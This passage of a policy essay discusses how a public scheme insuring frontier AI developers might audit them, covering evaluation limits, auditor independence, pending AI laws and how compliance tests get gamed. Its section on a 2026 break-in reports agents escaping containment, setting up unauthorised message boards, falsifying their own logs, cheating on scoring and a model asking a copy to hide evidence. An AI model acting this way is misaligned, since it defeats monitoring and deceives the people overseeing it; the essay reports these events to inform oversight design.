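The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR had reasons for each way of counting and considered none of the results robust. A public scheme might refuse cover to developers whose models have a time horizon above 40 hours unless they adopt extra safeguards. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards to get cover under two of the three methods but not under METR's usual one, for the same model and test runs.

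Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers set prices using performance test scores in place of missing claims data. That could work for a customer service agent, because an insurer can recreate the calls it will handle and count the mistakes. Using a score for catastrophic risk this way is much riskier, and any error in the score would also carry directly into the price.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. To learn from this judgment, a reader must trust both METR's experts and OpenAI's figures. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat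 the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

Even a stable time horizon would measure a model's ability, not how dangerous it is. A very capable model at a well-guarded company may be safer than a weaker one that is easy to steal.

### Could an audit have prevented the Hugging Face break-in?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a powerful research model available only to OpenAI's staff.

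Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They apparently wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal its answers, which early accounts had suggested was the motive.

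An outside test of OpenAI's public model could not have revealed the danger. METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks earlier, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Almost all the others ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident. These figures support its argument, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to place its own staff inside developers.

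However, METR had already recorded in its June evaluation that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, but added that nobody could check for better-hidden misconduct without deep access to the company's internal systems.

An auditor with that access might have done better. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An AAL-2 audit in June would have included staff interviews and records of past incidents, so the auditor could have learned that agents were communicating without permission. A security specialist could then have checked whether the test environment kept them apart. The test's developers estimate that 30% to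 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

In June these warnings would have been a few items among thousands, in a company running many experiments at once, and so harder to pick out than they are in hindsight. An auditor who sampled other teams could honestly have written a favourable report. OpenAI had a published framework, outside evaluators and a monitoring system, so it would probably have passed most of the eligibility tests that current proposals describe. Passing it would not clearly have been a mistake, because a scheme for $40 billion losses is not meant to exclude every developer that might have a much smaller accident.

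Some of what happened would have been very hard to foresee from tests of single agents. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR believes that together they achieved things they could not have achieved alone. The independence assumption behind the 3/*n* rule would have failed badly here, because what one agent learned changed what the others did.

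The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They partly succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, always on a small scale. This should worry auditors, who rely on logs at every assurance level. An auditor may have to confirm that a log is accurate before using it as evidence, particularly when the system under audit could have altered it.

Even after the break-in, the investigators saw only part of what had happened. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after asking for more complete data. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read them all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models involved. It made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

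OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. A reinsurer deciding whether to keep covering OpenAI would have cared about all three. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some information after it and the outside investigators published their findings.

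METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. A public scheme could write that access into its terms in advance, because a developer facing lawsuits after an accident has a strong incentive to negotiate over what outsiders may see.

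### What an auditor can still tell a reinsurer

Like Trout, Weil thinks insurers can price a risk without a long record of claims. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he adds that they don't need an exact probability of catastrophe either, because they can charge more where the evidence is thin. He also argues that largely the same precautions protect against ordinary and extreme losses. Better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring should reduce both, and he cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

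Auditing security, incident handling and governance is useful even when nobody can measure the remaining risk. An auditor can find out who is able to copy the model weights, how long staff take to stop an agent after an alarm, and whether a safety team has ever delayed a launch. Suppose two developers each receive 100 alarms in a month. One investigates all of them within a day, while the other leaves 40 unread. Nobody can convert that difference into a probability of a $40 billion loss, but a sensible insurer would still prefer the first developer.

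Weil's argument has limits, some of which he concedes. He doubts that extreme risks will affect premiums much, since a private insurer could not pay for a true catastrophe, and he wants public oversight of those risks. The precautions also overlap only partly. A developer could prevent thefts and contain its agents well and still cause the payment outage in the earlier example. There is also no direct evidence yet that AI developers with better audit results cause fewer severe accidents.

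GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes focusing on the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict them, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. A government could turn much of this into conditions an auditor can check. It might require a developer to monitor at least 95% of its internal agents' activity, report to the scheme every escape from a test environment, and let an outsider confirm that it has fixed known weaknesses. By METR's estimate, OpenAI would have failed the monitoring condition in July, and it would have known what to fix.

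The government should also be careful about what it announces when a developer passes an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors claim much less. A certificate that called a developer "safe" would encourage the same mistake, and officials might set aside too little money for the public layer. An auditor could defend a narrower statement, such as that the developer met the listed conditions between January and June.

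## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

Even a carefully limited finding is worth little if the auditor depended too heavily on fees to withhold it. In most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor that reports a serious failing may lose the client, and one known for strictness may win fewer clients.

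Letting developers choose their auditors can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five honest auditors has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer, and their mistakes are independent. The developer has a 10% chance of passing if the state picks the auditor, but a 41% chance if it can find out what all five would conclude before hiring one, because only one of them needs to be wrong.

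An eligibility test gives the developer much more to gain from a lenient audit. In the earlier example, a developer that buys the $20 million safety measure required for cover faces an average cost of $22.65 million a year. If a lenient auditor certifies the developer without the measure, that cost falls to $5.3 million. Leniency is worth about $17 million a year to the developer, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that a mid-level audit costs around $1 million. The state's expected payouts rise by $26.5 million a year without its knowledge.

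### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Under rules dating from 1996, each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

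The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

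Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private auditors. A random draw put 233 plants in the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

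- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

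Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the rechecks put 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

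Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the pool paid them, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system still placed 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the average fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers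 had reason to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could pay its auditor on the side if there were no rechecks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they were not randomly assigned.

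Two conditions in Gujarat would be harder to reproduce for AI. First, an engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can go back and measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe. Rechecks would work for part of an AI audit, since a second team could rerun a test of a model's safeguards or recount the alarms that staff left unread. Second, the Gujarat regulator punished offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest bad report.

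### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a good grade brought an official benefit, as passing an audit would in a public AI reinsurance scheme. Many of the top-rated mortgage securities later failed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that suggest fees were part of the problem. Griffin and Tang found that one credit rating agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had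 more business at stake. Neither study shows how much of the crisis was due to fees, since the agencies also misjudged the housing market.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that made issuers pay for credit ratings up front. An agency that has already collected its fee loses less by giving a low rating. The scheme could copy this rule and also require developers to disclose every auditor they approach, so that officials would notice if a developer hired a fifth auditor after four had raised concerns.

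Changing who pays the auditor would help less when a company deceives its auditor. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, an officially authorised German certifier, which approved the company's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or ordered a check of the implants. French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

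The court held that EU law had not imposed a general duty to do any of those things, although a certifier with evidence of a problem had to act on it. A state-assigned certifier could also have made the eight visits and learned nothing, but a firm that competes for manufacturers' fees has little reason to do more than the rules require. EU law now requires unannounced inspections of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

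### Who picks the auditor under the AI laws and bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, succeeded the Great American AI Act draft in July. It would create two kinds of auditor. One kind, which would need no licence, would be an outsider that a large developer hires each year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. As in Illinois, the auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

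A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier (IVO) to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The Commerce Department would license IVOs only if it found them independent of the AI industry and approved their methods. It would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

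The FRONTIER Act includes two provisions that a reinsurer would want. An IVO must send each report to the department and the developer simultaneously. The department can also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This could work like the Gujarat rechecks, although the bill does not require a different IVO to do it.

Other provisions of the bill discourage strictness. The developer still chooses its IVO, and the ban on result-based fees appears only in the section on compliance auditors, so the department would have to extend it to IVOs by regulation. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by their wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model destroyed $40 billion of property and injured nobody, no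 victim could sue the IVO that had approved it. This immunity leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness. The drafters probably included it because they feared that no firm would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt it.

| Law or proposal | Position in 2026 | Who picks the auditor | Who admits auditors | What an audit brings the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
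| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Developer | Commerce Department, for IVOs only | Compliance with the Act |
| Great American AI Act draft | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Developer | CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards | Compliance with the Act |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Enacted, with a pilot from July 2027 | Company, if it volunteers | Consumer protection department, up to five IVOs | Evidence that carries weight in court |
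| Ohio HB 628 | In committee in August | Company | Attorney general | A presumption against liability |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in September | Company, if it volunteers | Government Operations Agency | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Draft | Developer may pay, with no result-based fee | Commerce Department | Compliance with the Act |

None of these would have the state assign the auditor. Ohio's bill offers the most valuable reward for passing. According to CSIS, a verified company would be presumed not liable for the harms that the verification covers. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the IVO, or hiding risks discovered later. The more legal protection a pass gives, the more a company gains from finding a lenient auditor. Weil adds that a legal shield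 encourages a company to do only what earns the shield, whereas ordinary liability would reward any worthwhile precaution.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), described the accord as voluntary and said it covers internal controls and a board committee. A reinsurer could use such an auditor's report, but would first need to know who picked the auditor. Since the accord is voluntary, a company could stop using the auditor without breaking the law.

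### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law together with AB 1405 on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Weil had written on 29 July that SB 813 had failed. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* also reports the signing, and CalMatters' legislative record, *SB 813* (2026), lists the law as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

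The enacted law dropped the liability shield proposed in the 2025 version. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that version would have given certified developers an affirmative defence, a legal answer that can defeat a claim, against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. Under the enacted law, the fact that a company had an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Mondaq calls the meaning of that phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

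The laws do not require developers to have an audit, despite the CBS headline. Amendments of 24 August made this explicit, which BSA, a software industry group, welcomed. They also removed a proposed state commission on AI safety, as well as instructions for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. California will therefore decide who may call themselves an auditor without setting safety standards for models.

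The rules for auditors are stricter than those in most of the other texts. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check a company's compliance with state AI law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their records for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must report each year on any funding that could affect their independence.

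Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state officials to speed up their implementation. He also asked for recommendations, due by 16 November, on placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify the developers' frameworks. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline for opening the auditor registry, so a public scheme could not rely on the registry before the end of that year.

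### Whether insurers should do the checking

Weil thinks that licensing cannot resolve the conflict of interest. To keep verifiers strict, he argues, a government would need experts who could second-guess them and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government with such experts would have much less reason to outsource the work.

He would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers check them. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. It could hire the same specialists an IVO would. Its money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it also has reason to keep watching the developer and make it fix problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which doesn't require expertise in AI.

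Weil supports this with Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers originally backed. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, yet the tests remain credible because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it could hurt. Many victims of an AI accident would never have chosen the product, so customers put less pressure on developers to hire a strict auditor.

CSIS, whose paper was funded by the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, replies that IVOs differ from the rating agencies. They would hold public licences, and the Connecticut and Ohio texts bar their staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they verify. An insurer relying on an IVO's report would also still have its own money at risk on the policy.

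The reply is partly right. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over rating agencies in 2006, so CSIS's phrase "supervised by no one" is not quite accurate. But the same law barred the commission from regulating the substance of ratings. The FRONTIER Act would be a real improvement, because officials would have to approve an IVO's methods before it could start work. The ban on owning shares matters less, because an IVO can still depend on a client's fees. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence and risked losing it, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance until someone began to recheck them.

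The argument that insurers will be careful because their own money is at stake does not extend to extreme catastrophes. Weil himself concedes that, since no insurer could pay for one, an insurer has no more at stake there than a paid auditor. A public scheme exists to cover the losses that insurers could not pay.

In the worked example, private insurers pay $450 million of the $40 billion loss and the state pays $26.5 billion. If a deeper audit costing $1 million led the developer to halve its 0.2% yearly chance of the accident, the audit would save the state an average of $26.5 million a year but the insurers only $450,000, so the insurers would not buy it on these grounds alone. They might still pay for it if it also prevented smaller, more frequent losses, but they would choose its scope with those losses in mind.

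Weil's remedy is to add public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. With those additions, his proposal is closer to the IVO model than the dispute suggests, because under both the state would need people who can judge technical assessments.

### Three ways to hire the auditor

*State assignment.* An agency could collect a levy from frontier developers, draw an auditor for each developer from a list of qualified firms, and pay that auditor a flat fee. If it spent $3 million on each of five audits and $600,000 on rechecking each one, the levy would come to $18 million a year. That is less than the $26.5 million that one lenient pass would add to the state's expected payouts.

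The rechecks would have to work differently from those in Gujarat, where the regulator could sample from hundreds of plants. With five developers, rechecking one audit in five would typically leave a developer without a recheck for years. A second team should instead repeat about a fifth of the tests and record checks in every audit. The agency could pay a bonus for findings that the second team reproduces, such as the share of agent activity that a developer monitors. It could not do this for a judgement that a framework is adequate, because there would be no correct answer to compare it with.

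State assignment also answers part of Weil's objection about expertise. The Gujarat regulator did not have to judge each auditor's work itself, because engineering colleges repeated the measurements. But officials might want a gentle report on a company whose models the armed forces use, or a harsh one on a company that has criticised the government. Assigning auditors at random and publishing their reports would make either harder to arrange.

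Having insurers hire the auditors requires no new levy, and insurers already have reason to care about the lower layers. The arrangement fails if the developer insures itself through a captive insurer. The state could give insurers a larger stake by making them keep a share of the public layer. But even 1% would be $265 million, and most AI policies now cover at most $50 million.

Almost every current bill lets the developer hire its auditor from a licensed list, probably because this approach is the quickest to set up and developers dislike it least. The state could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring a flat fee in advance, fixing the auditor's term for several years so that the developer cannot dismiss it for a bad report, and paying another firm for rechecks. Together, these conditions would bring the design close to state assignment, except that the developer could still pick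 the firm it expected to be the most lenient.

The evidence is strongest for having the state assign auditors, and this suits the public layer best because the state has the most to lose there. Private insurers could still hire their own auditors for the lower layers. The state should be able to read those auditors' reports, since large differences between the two audits would be a good reason to re-examine the findings.

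### Few firms, and staff who change sides

All three designs depend on having enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer groups can examine a frontier developer in depth. The FRONTIER Act seems to have been drafted with a shortage in mind. The duty to retain an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department licensed one with room for a client, and Congress's audit office would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

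Assigning auditors at random achieves little when there are only three. If one has a financial tie to the developer, only two remain, and each will probably audit that developer again within a couple of years. The threat of losing a licence also weakens. If rechecks catch one lenient report in five, and leniency brings an auditor $1 million in extra business, the auditor must stand to lose more than $5 million if caught for leniency to be unprofitable. A licence could easily be worth that much, but auditors will be less deterred if they know that an agency with only three of them will hesitate to revoke one's licence.

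A guaranteed levy would help audit firms hire and train people, because they would know that work was coming. Accounting firms could supply more staff. California's AB 1405 already treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. Accountants know how to test records and controls, but they would need technical partners to judge a test of an AI model's biological weapons risk. A government institute could do the audits when every private firm had a conflict of interest.

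Paying auditors from a pool would not make them fully independent if the developer still controlled what they could see. METR takes no fee, but it depends on developers for access, and OpenAI had to approve one of its reports. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. A public scheme should therefore specify auditors' access in its own rules, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs.

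People on the developer's side can also have a financial stake in the auditor. An Anthropic co-founder, for instance, is an investor in AIUC. The Ohio bill, as CSIS describes it, bars an IVO's staff from owning shares in a developer, but that would not cover a developer's founder who owns shares in the IVO. The FRONTIER Act's rule for compliance auditors covers financial interests in both directions, but it refers to the developer's own interests and may not cover those of its founders. An eligibility rule should explicitly cover a developer's founders, directors and senior staff.

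People also move between auditors and AI developers. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. This stops people from checking their own recent work, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them next year, probably at much higher pay. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses that case by barring an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief took part in the company's audit for that firm during the previous year.

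A similar rule for AI would have to be narrow. Many people who can audit a frontier developer learned the work at one, so a ban on hiring them would further shrink a small field. Making evaluators wait a year before taking a job at a company they had assessed would do less harm, particularly if the levy paid for part of that year.

Auditors who work inside a developer for months may lose their impartiality. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and co-authors suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since audit firms that shaded their reports under one set of incentives reported far more honestly under another. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works alongside a safety team for four months would learn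 much more about the company than a visitor could, but may also come to like the team's members and trust their explanations. The scheme could keep that access and limit the attachment by rotating evaluators every year or so and having someone who has never met the developer's staff review the final report.

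## How compliance tests are gamed and become box-ticking

An impartial auditor can still pass a dangerous developer that has learned to satisfy the test without becoming safer. Economists connect this problem with Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s, when discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

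Suppose an insurer notices that AI developers with long safety reports have fewer accidents, because careful firms happen to write more. If it then refuses to cover firms with short reports, every firm will write a long one, and length will no longer indicate how careful a firm is.

A developer can game a compliance test without lying by shifting its effort to whatever the auditor measures, choosing an easier version of the test, or documenting a practice instead of following it.

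### Effort moves to what the auditor measures

In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure the results of only some. The worker has limited attention, so if pay depends heavily on the measured tasks, the worker shifts effort away from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out. They concluded that when an employer cannot measure an important task, it may do better to tie pay only weakly to the measured ones, or not at all.

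Suppose a developer has 20 safety staff, and the $40 billion accident could happen in two ways. Criminals could misuse its model, or the model could make a disastrous error, as in the payment outage. Each cause has a 0.1% chance per year of leading to the accident when ten people work on preventing it, and each doubling of those staff halves the chance. An auditor can test the safeguards against misuse but has no good test for errors. To pass the audit, the developer must put 16 people on misuse, which leaves four to work on errors.

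| Staff on misuse | Staff on errors | Yearly chance of the accident | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2% | $80 million |
| 16 | 4 | 0.3125% | $125 million |
| 16 | 10 | 0.1625% | $65 million |

If the developer moves six people across, its audit result improves but the total risk rises by more than half. Hiring six more people instead would prevent an average of $60 million in losses a year and cost $12 million, at $2 million each including the computing power they use. But the developer pays only $2.65 billion of any accident, so its own average losses would fall by about $4 million a year, and it would not hire them.

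The example assumes that work on misuse does nothing to prevent errors. If Weil is right that the same precautions protect against many kinds of accident, auditing the precautions against one kind would help prevent the others. The risk of neglect is greatest where a narrow test decides something very valuable, such as access to billions of dollars of cover.

Published safety frameworks concentrate on a few familiar dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks and gave nine of them zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The other three scored at most 10%. An auditor who checked only the commitments in these frameworks would spend nearly all the audit on dangers the companies had already listed.

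### Choosing an easier test

A developer may be able to choose a lenient auditor, and it can also make the test easier to pass. A developer passes a test for dangerous abilities when its model does badly, so it gains by not trying very hard to draw out strong performance.

Developer A in the earlier example promised not to release any model that gives useful help with biological weapons in more than 10% of attempts. Its staff might record 6% when they ask plain questions, and 15% after a month of rewording the requests and giving the model extra tools. They could honestly report either figure, but only the first is low enough for A to release the model.

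Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on whether the company accounts for later training, tools and other additions that could make a model more capable. None scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or help design the tests.

### Promising less

A developer has the most control over the test when it also writes the standard, as state laws allow. If a developer earns cover by keeping its own promises, the cheapest way to qualify is to promise less. A developer that has promised the $20 million safety measure must spend that sum every year to stay eligible, unless it deletes the promise, which costs nothing.

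Most companies have not promised much so far. Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without waiting for new science.

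The scores involve judgement. The researchers worked at SaferAI, and their criteria come from an earlier paper led by one of them. The scores are based on what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do.

Many of the commitments also leave an auditor little to check, because companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions to pause development.

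Some companies have also weakened their commitments:

| Framework | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards, and it would notify law enforcement "immediately" | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards, and it "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A danger threshold for AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and three named councils had oversight roles | The threshold refers to "historical rates" with no figure, and an unnamed "appropriate governance function" replaces the councils |
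| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | It implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment, and some of the hardest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes xAI and Google DeepMind made. They caution that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

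Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stricter safeguards to each new level of model ability. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising it. The ability levels had turned out to be ambiguous, since its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies did not settle whether they were dangerous. Governments had been slow to act. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. Semafor reported that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

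Anthropic says it could have defined its later safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. This is the company's own account, though it did drop the commitment openly.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, although it still mostly judges its own progress. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that the company would not keep.

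They also describe a flaw in the old policy that an insurance scheme could easily reproduce. Reaching a higher ability level would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. Under a public scheme, losing cover would be another reason.

Anthropic's revision of its policy shows how an eligibility test could go wrong, although no insurance depended on the policy and so the company was not gaming such a test. When the new version took effect, the company had the same safeguards as the day before but fewer commitments it could break. A scheme that insured developers on condition that they kept their own commitments would have treated it as a lower risk.

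A scheme could refuse to accept any weaker version of a safety framework, but developers would then promise very little at the start because they could never retreat. The scheme would probably do better to require published reasons for each change and reassess whether the new text is adequate. That could be a lot of work, since the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the eligibility rule would have to specify which document it covers.

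The government also could not simply require a minimum score like SaferAI's. Companies outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI got the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest this may be because such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. If the score decided who got cover, any developer could copy its rivals' best paragraphs and score roughly three times the median without changing its practices.

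### What cyber insurers learned from questionnaires

Cyber insurers have long made security measures a condition of cover, and they can use claims to judge the results. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which measures prevented attacks and reward customers for adopting them.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this did not happen. Insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires, and a truthful answer can hide a poor practice. A company may truthfully say that it encrypts its data but do it badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but have forgotten some old accounts.

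Most cyber insurers set prices by revenue and industry because they found it hard to judge a customer's security, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. A customer that improved its security would therefore pay the same premium. A surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, took insurers by surprise in 2019 and 2020, and they raised prices sharply. CSIS similarly concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers claimed.

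Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI insurance, so they want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports directly. Their evidence is a strong argument against an eligibility test that developers could pass by filling in a form, but a much weaker one against a test carried out by auditors, which is close to what they recommend.

Some companies appear to adopt security measures mainly to tick a box. Scott Stransky, who runs cyber risk analysis at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies install multi-factor authentication on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA".

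His team's data show that such an answer can mean little. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched customers' questionnaire answers with cyber incidents they reported to insurers between November 2020 and November 2021. For each question, the analysts divided the incident rate among companies that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. A ratio above one means that companies that answered yes had a lower incident rate.

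Requiring multi-factor authentication for remote logins scored 1.25. Requiring it for administrators scored 0.85, and requiring it for the most sensitive data scored 0.84, so companies that said yes to either had slightly more incidents. Companies that said yes to all three did better, scoring 1.44.

Other answers were much more informative. Using software that automatically enforces secure settings on a company's computers scored 5.58, and having a target of fixing serious flaws within a week scored 2.19. A questionnaire can therefore help an insurer even when nobody checks the answers.

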